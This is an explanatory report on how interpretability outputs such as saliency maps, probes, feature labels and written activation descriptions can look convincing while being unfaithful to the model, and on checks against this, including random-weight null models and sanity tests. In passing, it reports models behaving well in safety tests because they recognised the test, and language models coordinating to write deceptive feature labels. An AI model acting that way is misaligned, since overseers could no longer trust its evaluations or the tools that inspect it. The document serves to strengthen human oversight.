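# Convincing but Wrong Interpretability Outputs and the Risk to Human Oversight

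## What interpretability outputs claim, and how they can look right and be wrong

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights, rather than setting them by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Interpretability tools turn part of those mechanisms into an interpretability output, which is something a person can read, such as a picture, score, label or text.

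Such outputs matter most to an overseer, a person who uses evidence about an AI system to decide whether to trust, correct, release or stop it. Behaviour alone may not provide enough evidence. For instance, a model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test, without mentioning this in its answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used interpretability outputs to look for this kind of unspoken recognition when it audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. But an output can make excellent sense to its reader and still be wrong about the model. A degraded output, one whose link to what the model computes is weak or absent, may look no different from a sound one.

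### The kinds of output and their claims

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the text. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, each of these lists has 3,584 numbers. An activation carries information about the text so far and about what the model will do next, but people can't read that information directly from the numbers, and the numbers alone are not a claim that anyone could check. Probes, sparse autoencoders and written descriptions are all used to try to make activations understandable.

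An attribution map shows how much each part of an input mattered to the model's answer, usually as a heat map over an image or as coloured words in a text. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe two families of attribution tools in *Interpreto*, a paper on a software library for them. Some tools alter or remove parts of the input and record how the answer changes, while others calculate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each part. The claim is only that the answer depended more on the bright parts than on the dark ones. A bright patch over a dog's head does not show that the model has any notion of a head. Poché and colleagues also warn that similar scores from different methods can mean different things, so the claim is incomplete without the name of the method.

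A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth or deception, from a model's activations. A researcher trains it on activations from sentences already known to have or lack the property, such as true and false statements, and then uses it to score new activations. The score is meant to show that an activation contains information about the property. An overseer usually also wants to know whether the model uses that information, which a probe alone cannot show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, makes this distinction between encoded and used information, and Sharkey and colleagues make a similar one between correlation and cause. A model's activations could reflect a sentence's falsity, just as they reflect its length, without either affecting the answer.

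A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned list. The one examined in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has 16,384 features for the 3,584 numbers in a Gemma activation, and in such networks fewer than 1% of the features are typically active on any one input. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, but training rewards only rebuilding the activation accurately from few features, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The features therefore have no names when training ends.

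Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a feature label, a short description of what the passages share. The label might be "mathematics" for a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", while a good label for one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" would mention misspelling. A language model often also helps produce a label score, which measures how well the label predicts where the feature is active. Labelling a feature implies both that it stands for one concept and that the label names that concept.

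Written descriptions of activations look most like a direct answer. The method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The text is presented as a description of what the activation contains. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. The text is readable because both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, and because a penalty discourages drifting from that starting point.

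Šekrst and Geld conclude that successfully rebuilding an activation from a text shows that the text identifies the activation, as a number plate identifies a car, but not that the text describes it accurately. The descriptions contain confabulations, which are specific claims that the source text contradicts or does not support. For a prompt about a carrot and a rabbit, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. An overseer can catch that error by reading the prompt. A claim about the model's reasoning is harder to verify, as Anthropic concedes, because there is no text to check it against.

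### Plausible and faithful

An interpretability output is plausible if it makes sense to a human reader, and faithful if it is true of what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the distinction its usual form and complained that much research conflated the two.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming messages into urgent and routine. Nearly all the urgent messages in the training data came from a phone app that adds the line "Sent from mobile", and the model learned to rely on that line alone. An overseer asks for an attribution map of the message "Chest pain since noon. Sent from mobile." One tool highlights "chest pain". This map is plausible but unfaithful, and an overseer who believes it will approve a model that misses heart attacks reported from a desktop computer. Another tool highlights "Sent from mobile",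 which looks like a malfunction but is correct. If the developers then retrain the model to rely on symptoms, a map highlighting "chest pain" will be faithful, even though it looks identical to the earlier unfaithful one. The overseer therefore can't tell from the map alone which model produced it.

Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, because people who approve of an output are measuring its plausibility. To judge its faithfulness, they would have to understand the model so well that they would not need the output.

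An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is true, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that colours random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking maps, catch more of the model's errors and perform better at their task, although every map is false by construction. Written descriptions may have a milder form of this problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard training makes the texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who worked with Claude models, had found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat over training. The trends differ, but in neither study did the details become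 more accurate as the texts became more informative.

The harm depends on how the reader uses the output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would at least distrust one that made no sense. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an output can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction was correct. A convincing output is therefore not evidence that the prediction is right either.

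Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any readable account of a large network leaves things out, so for some inputs it will differ from what the network does, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful account will probably never exist. They propose asking whether an output is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. The degree is hard to measure because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and compare the output with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem. Overseers therefore have reason to use several checks that would fail in different ways, and to be wary of any single number offered as a measure of faithfulness.

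### Where an output degrades

An interpretability output depends on the model under study, the tool, and the step that puts the result into words, and any of these can be poor. Poché and colleagues observe that when a concept makes no sense to a reader, the fault may lie in the model, the learned list of concepts or the interpretation, and that researchers lack ways to tell which. An overseer faces a harder problem when a concept makes sense but has one of the same faults.

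Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort model faults into bad training data, bad weights (for example, when a programming error resets them) and inputs unlike the training data. To create a data fault, they trained an image classifier on birds that always appeared against sky and dogs that always appeared against bamboo. It then scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. Such a model has learned something other than what the reader expects, and a good tool should reveal it. An untrained network, by contrast, has learned nothing, so any output that seems to reveal a learned concept is wrong. Yet *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports of plausible output from random networks for attribution maps, probes and sparse autoencoders.

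An interpretability tool can fail even when the model it describes works well. In Kim and colleagues' study, one expert found a feature that was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and a neighbouring feature that was active only on "state". The sparse autoencoder had apparently split words beginning with "sta" at an arbitrary point. Each feature's label was accurate, and the expert could see the fault only by comparing the two. An overseer who switched off the first feature to remove the "sta" pattern would have missed the common word "state".

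Interpretability tools also leave things out. Anthropic's written descriptions cover a single layer of the model, and they let the second copy recover about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. If a description doesn't mention something, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could treat such an omission as clearing the model.

The wording step can introduce an error into a sound result. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labelled "belt". Other labels in the study were too broad, or covered only the main thing that a mixed feature responds to. Maps and probes also have a wording step, which a person often performs without noticing. For example, someone may give the heading "deception score" to a probe that separates true sentences from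 false ones on one set of examples. With written descriptions, the same network serves as the tool and does the wording, so it is harder to tell which went wrong.

The right repair depends on where the fault lies, since rewriting labels does not fix a badly fitted sparse autoencoder. In Kim and colleagues' study, three experts each reached final verdicts by hand on about a hundred features, and a much less accurate classifier extended those verdicts to the rest of the 16,384. By this method, 45 to 51% of features were well explained. Another 43 to 46% had no coherent pattern, which is a fault of the autoencoder, and only 5 to 9% had a pattern that the label missed. These shares are rough, but all three experts agreed that incoherent features were the main source of failure. When a rule that relied on scores alone was tested on a reference set of 233 features, it passed 58% of the incoherent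 ones as well explained.

Nobody intended any of these errors. Adebayo and colleagues also limit their study to unintended errors, but they note that people can manipulate attribution maps on purpose. Kim and colleagues cite work in which language models coordinated to write deceptive feature labels. Detecting deliberate deception requires tests designed to withstand an opponent. Checks for honest error are a minimum, and passing them gives no assurance against somebody who knows what the checks are.

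### The overseer's sequence of steps

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. An overseer typically receives the results of the first two steps and has to see to the third. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) relays a criticism by the researchers Leavitt and Morcos that heat maps and similar visualisations often serve as aids to intuition and do not commit anyone to a statement that could turn out false. Such an output cannot be tested until someone writes down a statement of that kind.

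1. Write down the claim, with the model, the kind of input and the result that would refute it. "The model goes by symptoms" is too loose. "On last month's messages, deleting the symptom words changes the sorting more often than deleting the same number of other words" can fail.
2. Compare the output with one from a null model, a comparison model known to lack the thing in question, such as the same network with random weights.
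3. Apply the checks for that kind of output. A map, a probe, a feature label and a written description go wrong in different ways, and a test that suits one may be meaningless for another.
4. Intervene in the model. Change the part that the claim names and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.
5. Test the readers, by giving them sound and broken outputs without saying which is which.
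6. Estimate the error rate, including false trust, the share of the answers a person accepts that are in fact wrong.
7. Decide whether to trust, correct, release or stop the system, and how much the output should count in that decision.

The steps are ordered very roughly from least to most demanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several null models need no more than one pass of data through the network, whereas Šekrst and Geld note that explanations tested by intervention have so far taken much human effort for each prompt. An output that fails an early step can be set aside before anyone does the more demanding ones. An output that passes still needs the later steps, since several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports a case that the sequence should catch. Two methods for explaining language models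 looked plausible under the standard tools, and the researchers found their faults only by testing the underlying assumptions.

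## Comparing the output with one from a model that has learned nothing

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each voxel separately for a difference between when the photographs are shown and the rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand tests. Several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

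The mistake was not correcting for the number of tests. A threshold of one in a thousand, applied 8,064 times, lets through about eight voxels on average when there is nothing to find. Neighbouring voxels have similar noise, so false alarms tend to come in clumps, which look more like a brain region than scattered dots would. One standard correction limits the chance of any false alarm across all the tests, and another limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. No voxel remained under either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

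Many published studies had skipped this step. For the journal version of the salmon paper, Bennett and colleagues found that only 60 to 75% of the brain-scanning studies published in five journals in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* reports the team's estimate that the uncorrected share later fell to 10%. That may be optimistic, since *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

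The salmon was informative because everybody knew the right answer in advance. A null model plays the same part for a neural network.

### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a small experiment modelled on the dead salmon study. The researchers took BERT, an early language model from Google, and set all its weights at random. They ran 300 film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each review, and looked for differences between favourable and unfavourable reviews. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated significantly with sentiment. A simple probe also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of reviews it was not trained on.

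An untrained network turns each word into a random list of numbers, but the same word always gets the same list. The average of these lists over a review therefore still depends on which words occur in it. Although the network has learned nothing, a probe can learn that the contributions of "awful" and "boring" to the average go with bad reviews.

A dead salmon's voxels carry no information about photographs, so the positive results were due to chance, and a correction for multiple tests removes them. Unlike those voxels, a random BERT's activations carry information about film reviews, so the probe may still succeed after such a correction. That success would not show that the model has learned to represent sentiment.

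### Four ways for a finding to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four types of failure. Estimation error, the familiar one, occurs when a finding rests on limited data and a different sample would have changed it. The salmon's 16 voxels are an example. More data helps, as does reporting an accurate margin of error.

Misspecification means that none of the explanations under consideration fits the model well. A researcher who looks only for concepts that lie along straight lines in the activations will always find a best straight line, even if the model stores the concept in some other form. A sign of misspecification is that the error stays high however much data the researcher collects. The paper therefore recommends reporting how well the best explanation fits.

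Non-identifiability means that several different explanations fit equally well, and the paper treats it as the main cause of the field's problems. Its smallest example is a model with one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If an analyst switches B off, the output is still always right, so the explanation "only A matters" gets a perfect score. "Only B matters" gets one too. The two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them, and neither can testing more inputs. But forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, which rules out "only B matters". The same test on B rules out "only A matters" and leaves the correct explanation, that both parts matter.

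The fourth type of failure is a mismatch between what someone measured and what they claim. A probe's accuracy measures how well it recovers sentiment from the activations. The random BERT shows that a probe can do this even when the model has learned nothing about sentiment. A null model helps mostly with this type of failure, because the difference in accuracy between the trained and untrained networks is closer to what people mean by "learned" than the raw accuracy is. A null model does little about non-identifiability.

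### Choosing the null model

A good null model lacks the property being tested but otherwise closely resembles the real model. Researchers can build one in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Null model | What stays the same | What a clearly better result on the real model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | The network's layout and the input | Training made a difference |
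| Random weights matched in scale to the trained ones | Also the typical size of the weights | The learned pattern of weights made a difference, and not just their size |
| Shuffled training labels | The trained model and its activations | The activations have some relation to the labels |
| Partly trained checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | Everything learned up to that point | Later training made a difference |
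| Noise in place of input | The trained weights | The result depends on regularities in the input |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used three of these. They tested a family of models with the weights they had before training, and with new random weights that matched the mean and spread of each block of trained weights. For the noise condition, they replaced the numbers that stand for each word with fresh random numbers at every occurrence, so a word no longer had a consistent representation. On several measures, the models with matched random weights resembled the trained model more than the models with their starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is responsible. If so, comparing a trained model only with its starting weights can lead researchers to attribute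 to learning a difference that comes from the size of the weights.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had the open model OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while they disturbed its activations at one of them. They then used a probe to identify that sentence from a later activation. Chance is 11.1%, and a probe given shuffled labels scored 11.3%. On the untrained network the real probe scored 37.2%, which, compared only with the shuffled-label score, would suggest that a network with no training had learned to represent the location. The probe reached 98.3% after 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training and 99.1% on the released base model. That final score is 62 percentage points above the untrained network's but less than one point above the early checkpoint's. Yet over that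 later period of training, the accuracy of the model's own answers to the question rose from chance to 89.6%, so the location becoming much easier for a probe to read can't explain the improvement.

Shuffling is often too weak a standard because it destroys structure that even an untrained network would have. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics. Such networks compute smooth functions whether or not they are trained, and shuffling a physical quantity across positions destroys its smoothness, so every quantity tested easily beat its shuffled version. They therefore compared the trained networks with untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations, which had learned something, but not the equation in question. The trained networks still came out far ahead in this more demanding comparison. For one term of an equation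 describing fluid flow, a probe recovered 66% of the variation in the trained case, but less than 8% in 95% of the comparison networks. Patil and colleagues then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held.

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models of biological data and calls the choice of null one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest check requires a result to beat the 95th percentile of every kind of null. That is probably too severe for exploratory work, but it removes the temptation to report only the null that a result happens to beat.

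Researchers can also randomise the tool and leave the model unchanged. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect that a model has been further trained on example answers. The signal was far outside the variation between repeated training runs, and it remained when the researchers replaced the autoencoder's learned features with random directions. The detection was still valid, but it was not evidence about the learned features. The researchers tried only one set of random directions, so the control needs repeating.

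### From a comparison to a p-value

A single random copy is an unreliable baseline because random copies differ among themselves. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which examines models of brain-wave recordings, found that two random versions of the same network differed by 0.030 on average when probed on the same task. In the worst case, one scored 0.857 and the other 0.741, so the trained model would have looked much better compared with the second than with the first. It is more reliable to make many random copies and see where the trained model's score falls among theirs.

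Take an invented example. A probe for deception scores 71% on a trained model, where guessing would give 50%. With 1,000 test sentences, a gap of 21 points is about 13 times the typical random variation, so chance is out of the question. The overseer now asks for the same analysis on 20 copies of the network with random weights, with a new probe trained on each copy. Their average is 66%, and 2 of the 20 reach 71% or more. The p-value, which is the probability of doing at least this well if training made no difference, comes from a simple formula:

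p = (b + 1) / (m + 1) = (2 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.14

Here m is the number of random copies and b is the number that did at least as well as the trained model. If training made no difference, the trained model's score would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. It came third, and the probability of coming third or better is 3 in 21, or about 0.14, well above the customary limit of 0.05. So although the result was overwhelming when compared with chance, it is unremarkable when compared with the random copies.

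The added ones are needed because the more obvious ratio, b divided by m, is too favourable to the finding, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. By their formula, someone who uses that ratio with 20 copies and a limit of 5% will raise a false alarm 9.5% of the time. The ratio can also be exactly zero, which makes no sense for a finite number of draws. In their genetics example, if a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple tests can remove those zeros.

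With 20 random copies, the smallest p-value the correct formula can give is 1/21, or 0.048, which is low enough for one test. But an overseer who tests all twelve layers of a network is more likely to get a false positive, as in the salmon study. The simplest correction divides the limit of 0.05 by twelve, and a result can then pass only if there are at least 239 random copies. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brains, three contrasts between trained and random-weight models were significant individually, but none were after correction for the full set of twelve tests.

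The p-value also does not measure how much training added. In the invented example, the increase is 5 points, from 66% to 71%, and a p-value of 0.14 does not show that this increase is zero. With more copies, or less variation among them, a 5-point increase might be distinguishable from chance. An overseer should ask for both the p-value and the size of the increase.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three real cases, each with 100 random copies. For sentiment, tested on 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a large margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. The third case concerns a well-known finding that language models hold a kind of map,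 from which a probe can read the latitude and longitude of places. In a small model called Pythia-160m, the numbers that represent the words before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% remained after a pass through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so the model does learn some geography beyond what the word representations hold, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

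Results on medical data are just as uneven. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a probe on the brain-wave model BIOT scored 0.836 with trained weights and 0.835 with random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one data set, a probe on another model, REVE, scored 0.793 with trained weights and 0.691 with random ones. The BIOT comparison used only one random copy of the model, so it could be off by a few hundredths, but it gives no reason to think training helped. The trained score alone doesn't seem to be enough to tell whether training made a difference.

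### What failing and passing mean

One objection is that an output from a random network need not be false. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that such networks largely preserve the geometry of their input, well enough for someone to recover the original data from the activations. Heap and colleagues make a simple version of this argument for sparse autoencoders. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few items from a list D, so that x = Dz, where z records which items are present and how strongly. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces Wx = (WD)z. The list is now WD, but z is unchanged, so the same few items are present in the same amounts. A tool that finds them has found something real, and Heap and colleagues accept that it may be interpreting the random network faithfully. Engineers can also use this effect. *No Training Required* (2019) reports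 surprisingly good sentence classification from untrained networks placed on top of trained word representations.

The objection is right, and it limits what a failed comparison can show. In the parts-of-speech case, the researchers point out that the layers that failed do contain information about nouns and verbs. The failure only removes the evidence that training put it there. Whether that matters depends on the claim the overseer wrote down at the start. If the claim is that a probe flags deceptive answers in new conversations, the probe may do so reliably even if it relies on little more than word choice, and the overseer can find out by testing it on new conversations. But a probe that works equally well on a random network doesn't support the claim that the model has an internal representation of its own deception.

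A method that partly fails this comparison can still support a narrower claim. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for signs in a model's activations that it has memorised a text. In a small untrained model, the average effect was +0.188, about three fifths of the +0.323 in the trained one. But the effect in the untrained model was largest at the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, whereas in the trained model it peaked at the fourth and was still present at the sixth. The paper therefore bases its claims only on the deep layers. This seems the right response to a partial failure, but the pattern was noticed after the fact and should be tested on another model.

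The other objection is that the test is too easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the removal of such artefacts "a very low bar", and some tools clear it easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for readable features that found none in random copies of two models. In a random copy of a third model, it found one, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", and the researchers dismissed it as incoherent. This is good evidence that the readable features in the trained models come from training, but it doesn't show that anyone has described them correctly or that the models use them.

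An output can pass this comparison and still be wrong about what the model relies on. The invented hospital model from earlier sorted messages by the line "Sent from mobile", but one tool highlighted "chest pain" instead. Suppose the overseer runs that tool on twenty copies of the network with random weights and gets highlights scattered over arbitrary words. The highlights from the trained model are clearly different, so they pass.

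## Checking an attribution map

The hospital's tool passed because its highlights depend in some way on what the model learned. Attribution tools compute quite different things, and the highlights from some popular ones may not depend on what the model learned at all. An overseer needs to know which formula produced a map and how that formula behaves when someone deliberately breaks the model.

### What the formulas measure

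The table gives four common formulas for attribution maps, also called saliency maps, following the definitions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In these formulas, x is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and S(x) is the score that the model gives to one possible answer, such as "dog".

| Method | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
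| Gradient | ∂S/∂x | How fast the score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount |
| Gradient times input | x · ∂S/∂x, pixel by pixel | That sensitivity multiplied by the pixel's own value |
| Integrated gradients | (x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x dα | The pixel's average sensitivity as the picture fades in from a baseline b, multiplied by the pixel's total change |
| Guided backpropagation | Rₗ = Rₗ₊₁ if Rₗ₊₁ > 0 and fₗ > 0, otherwise 0 | How much signal reaches the pixel from the score when the backward pass drops every negative signal |

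If a model only adds up weighted pixels, its gradient is the list of weights, and gradient times input gives each pixel's share of the score. In a real network, once the score has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even for a pixel that did much to raise the score. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, usually a black picture, to the picture being explained. Their values add up to S(x) − S(b), the picture's score minus the baseline's.

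Guided backpropagation changes how a program computes the gradient. The program works backwards from the score, layer by layer, and normally blocks the signal at any unit whose output was zero for that input. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. The resulting pictures are crisp, but they no longer show the gradient of the score, and it is hard to say exactly what they do show.

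The results below also involve GradCAM and Guided GradCAM. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which has a coarse grid of values for each learned pattern. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and keeps only the positive values. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

### Breaking the model on purpose

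The designers of attribution methods had compared them mainly by eye. Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* how successive methods produced clearer-looking maps without any quantitative test of whether the maps reflected the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two such tests. Both assume that a map can't help anyone find faults in a model if the map stays the same when the model loses what it has learned.

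The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a model's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. The main model was Inception v3, a photograph classifier randomised in 17 stages, but the test also covered smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps hardly did, however much of the network was random.

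For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. A network can only do this by memorising the pictures, and on new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues compare the test to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a scan's map stays the same after a network is trained on the random diagnoses, the map did not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

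Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. The researchers also computed a rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels by value. It is 1 if the rankings agree and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

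Visual inspection and the numerical measure give different results because they depend on different features of the map. A pixel's sign records whether it counted for or against the answer, and randomising the top layers scrambles the signs. Viewers mostly notice where the strong pixels are, and these still trace the bird. Many displays show only strength, so they discard the sign, which was the one part of the map that depended on the model. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to test it, even without the evidence from people who used such maps to judge defective dog classifiers.

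### Why a random network draws a recognisable bird

One reason is arithmetic. We can see this by computing gradient times input twice for an invented picture of two dark and two bright pixels, once with a trained model's gradients and once with random numbers in their place.

| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.3 | +0.03 |
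| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.08 | +0.9 | +0.18 |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.48 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| 1.0 | +0.7 | +0.70 | +0.6 | +0.60 |

Without their signs, the two columns of products rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Both maps show two faint pixels and two strong ones, as the picture itself does. With signs, the correlation is only 0.2, because the third pixel changes from strong evidence for the answer to strong evidence against it. Flipping the sign of every random gradient would give an equally likely draw with a correlation of −0.2, so the signed correlation averages zero over many draws. The gradients alone do not agree even without signs, since their rank correlation in this example is −0.2.

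The effect is strongest for pictures with a black background, where a pixel value of zero makes the product zero whatever the gradient is. Integrated gradients contain the same multiplier in the form (x − b). Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured its influence in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. When they left it out, the maps of a photograph looked random from the third stage of randomisation on, and were about half as similar to the original map as they were with the multiplier.

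The problem largely disappeared on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether sentences from film reviews were favourable, then randomised it from the top layer down. The coloured words soon looked arbitrary, with or without the multiplier. The tool scores a word by adding up the scores of the hundreds of numbers that represent it. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, so little of the input's own pattern remains. This is encouraging for tools like the hospital's, although the evidence comes from one model and a few sentences.

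Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplier. The two versions measure different things, since values without the multiplier no longer add up to a difference in score. But if the pattern that convinced the reader appears only with the multiplier, it probably comes from the picture.

The network's architecture also helps make the bird visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random filter that covers three by three pixels. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Across a uniform patch of sky, the same pattern of units is active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at the bird's outline, so the outline appears in the map. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the maps.

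Guided backpropagation also seems to partly reconstruct the input, according to a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) that Adebayo and colleagues cite. Its map for a photo of a bird can therefore look like a bird regardless of how the model classifies the photo.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that a family of methods with modified backward rules produces maps that are almost independent of the network's later layers. Many of these rules pass back only positive contributions. To compute the map, they start with a vector that selects the answer to be explained and multiply it by one matrix per layer, none of which has negative entries. Each multiplication makes the vectors for different answers more alike.

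Suppose each layer has two units and passes 60% of a unit's signal straight down and 40% across. If all the signal starts at "cat", the two units below hold it in the ratio 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and 50.4:49.6 after three. If it all starts at "dog", the ratios are 40:60, 48:52 and 49.6:50.4. Three layers have nearly erased the difference between the answers. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long enough product of such matrices gives the same map for every answer, apart from its overall strength. The display normalises that difference away.

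Sixt and colleagues showed the effect on a picture containing a cat and a dog. In the widely used network VGG-16, the map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles spaniel". Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. The stakes can be high. One study they mention used one of the failing rules to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

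*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably, arguing that they represent the input information that goes into a decision and that people misread them as importance scores. It also notes that such methods have detected spurious correlations. On this view, a recognisable bird in the map does not necessarily mean the method has failed. But a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot help an overseer understand why the model chose one over the other.

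### The dispute over the test

Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that the test discarded the signs of the attribution values. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that integrated gradients pass when the signs are kept, which agrees with the signed correlation in the original study. The attribution values depend on the model, but the picture that most readers see shows little of this dependence.

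Binder and colleagues raise two more serious problems. One is that noise scores well. SSIM, the usual measure of similarity between two maps, contains a factor that is roughly twice their covariance divided by the sum of their variances. Two unrelated patterns of random dots have a covariance of zero, so a tool that drew fresh dots every time would produce maps with low similarity and get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise. A low similarity may therefore mean that a map depends on the model, or only that it is noisy.

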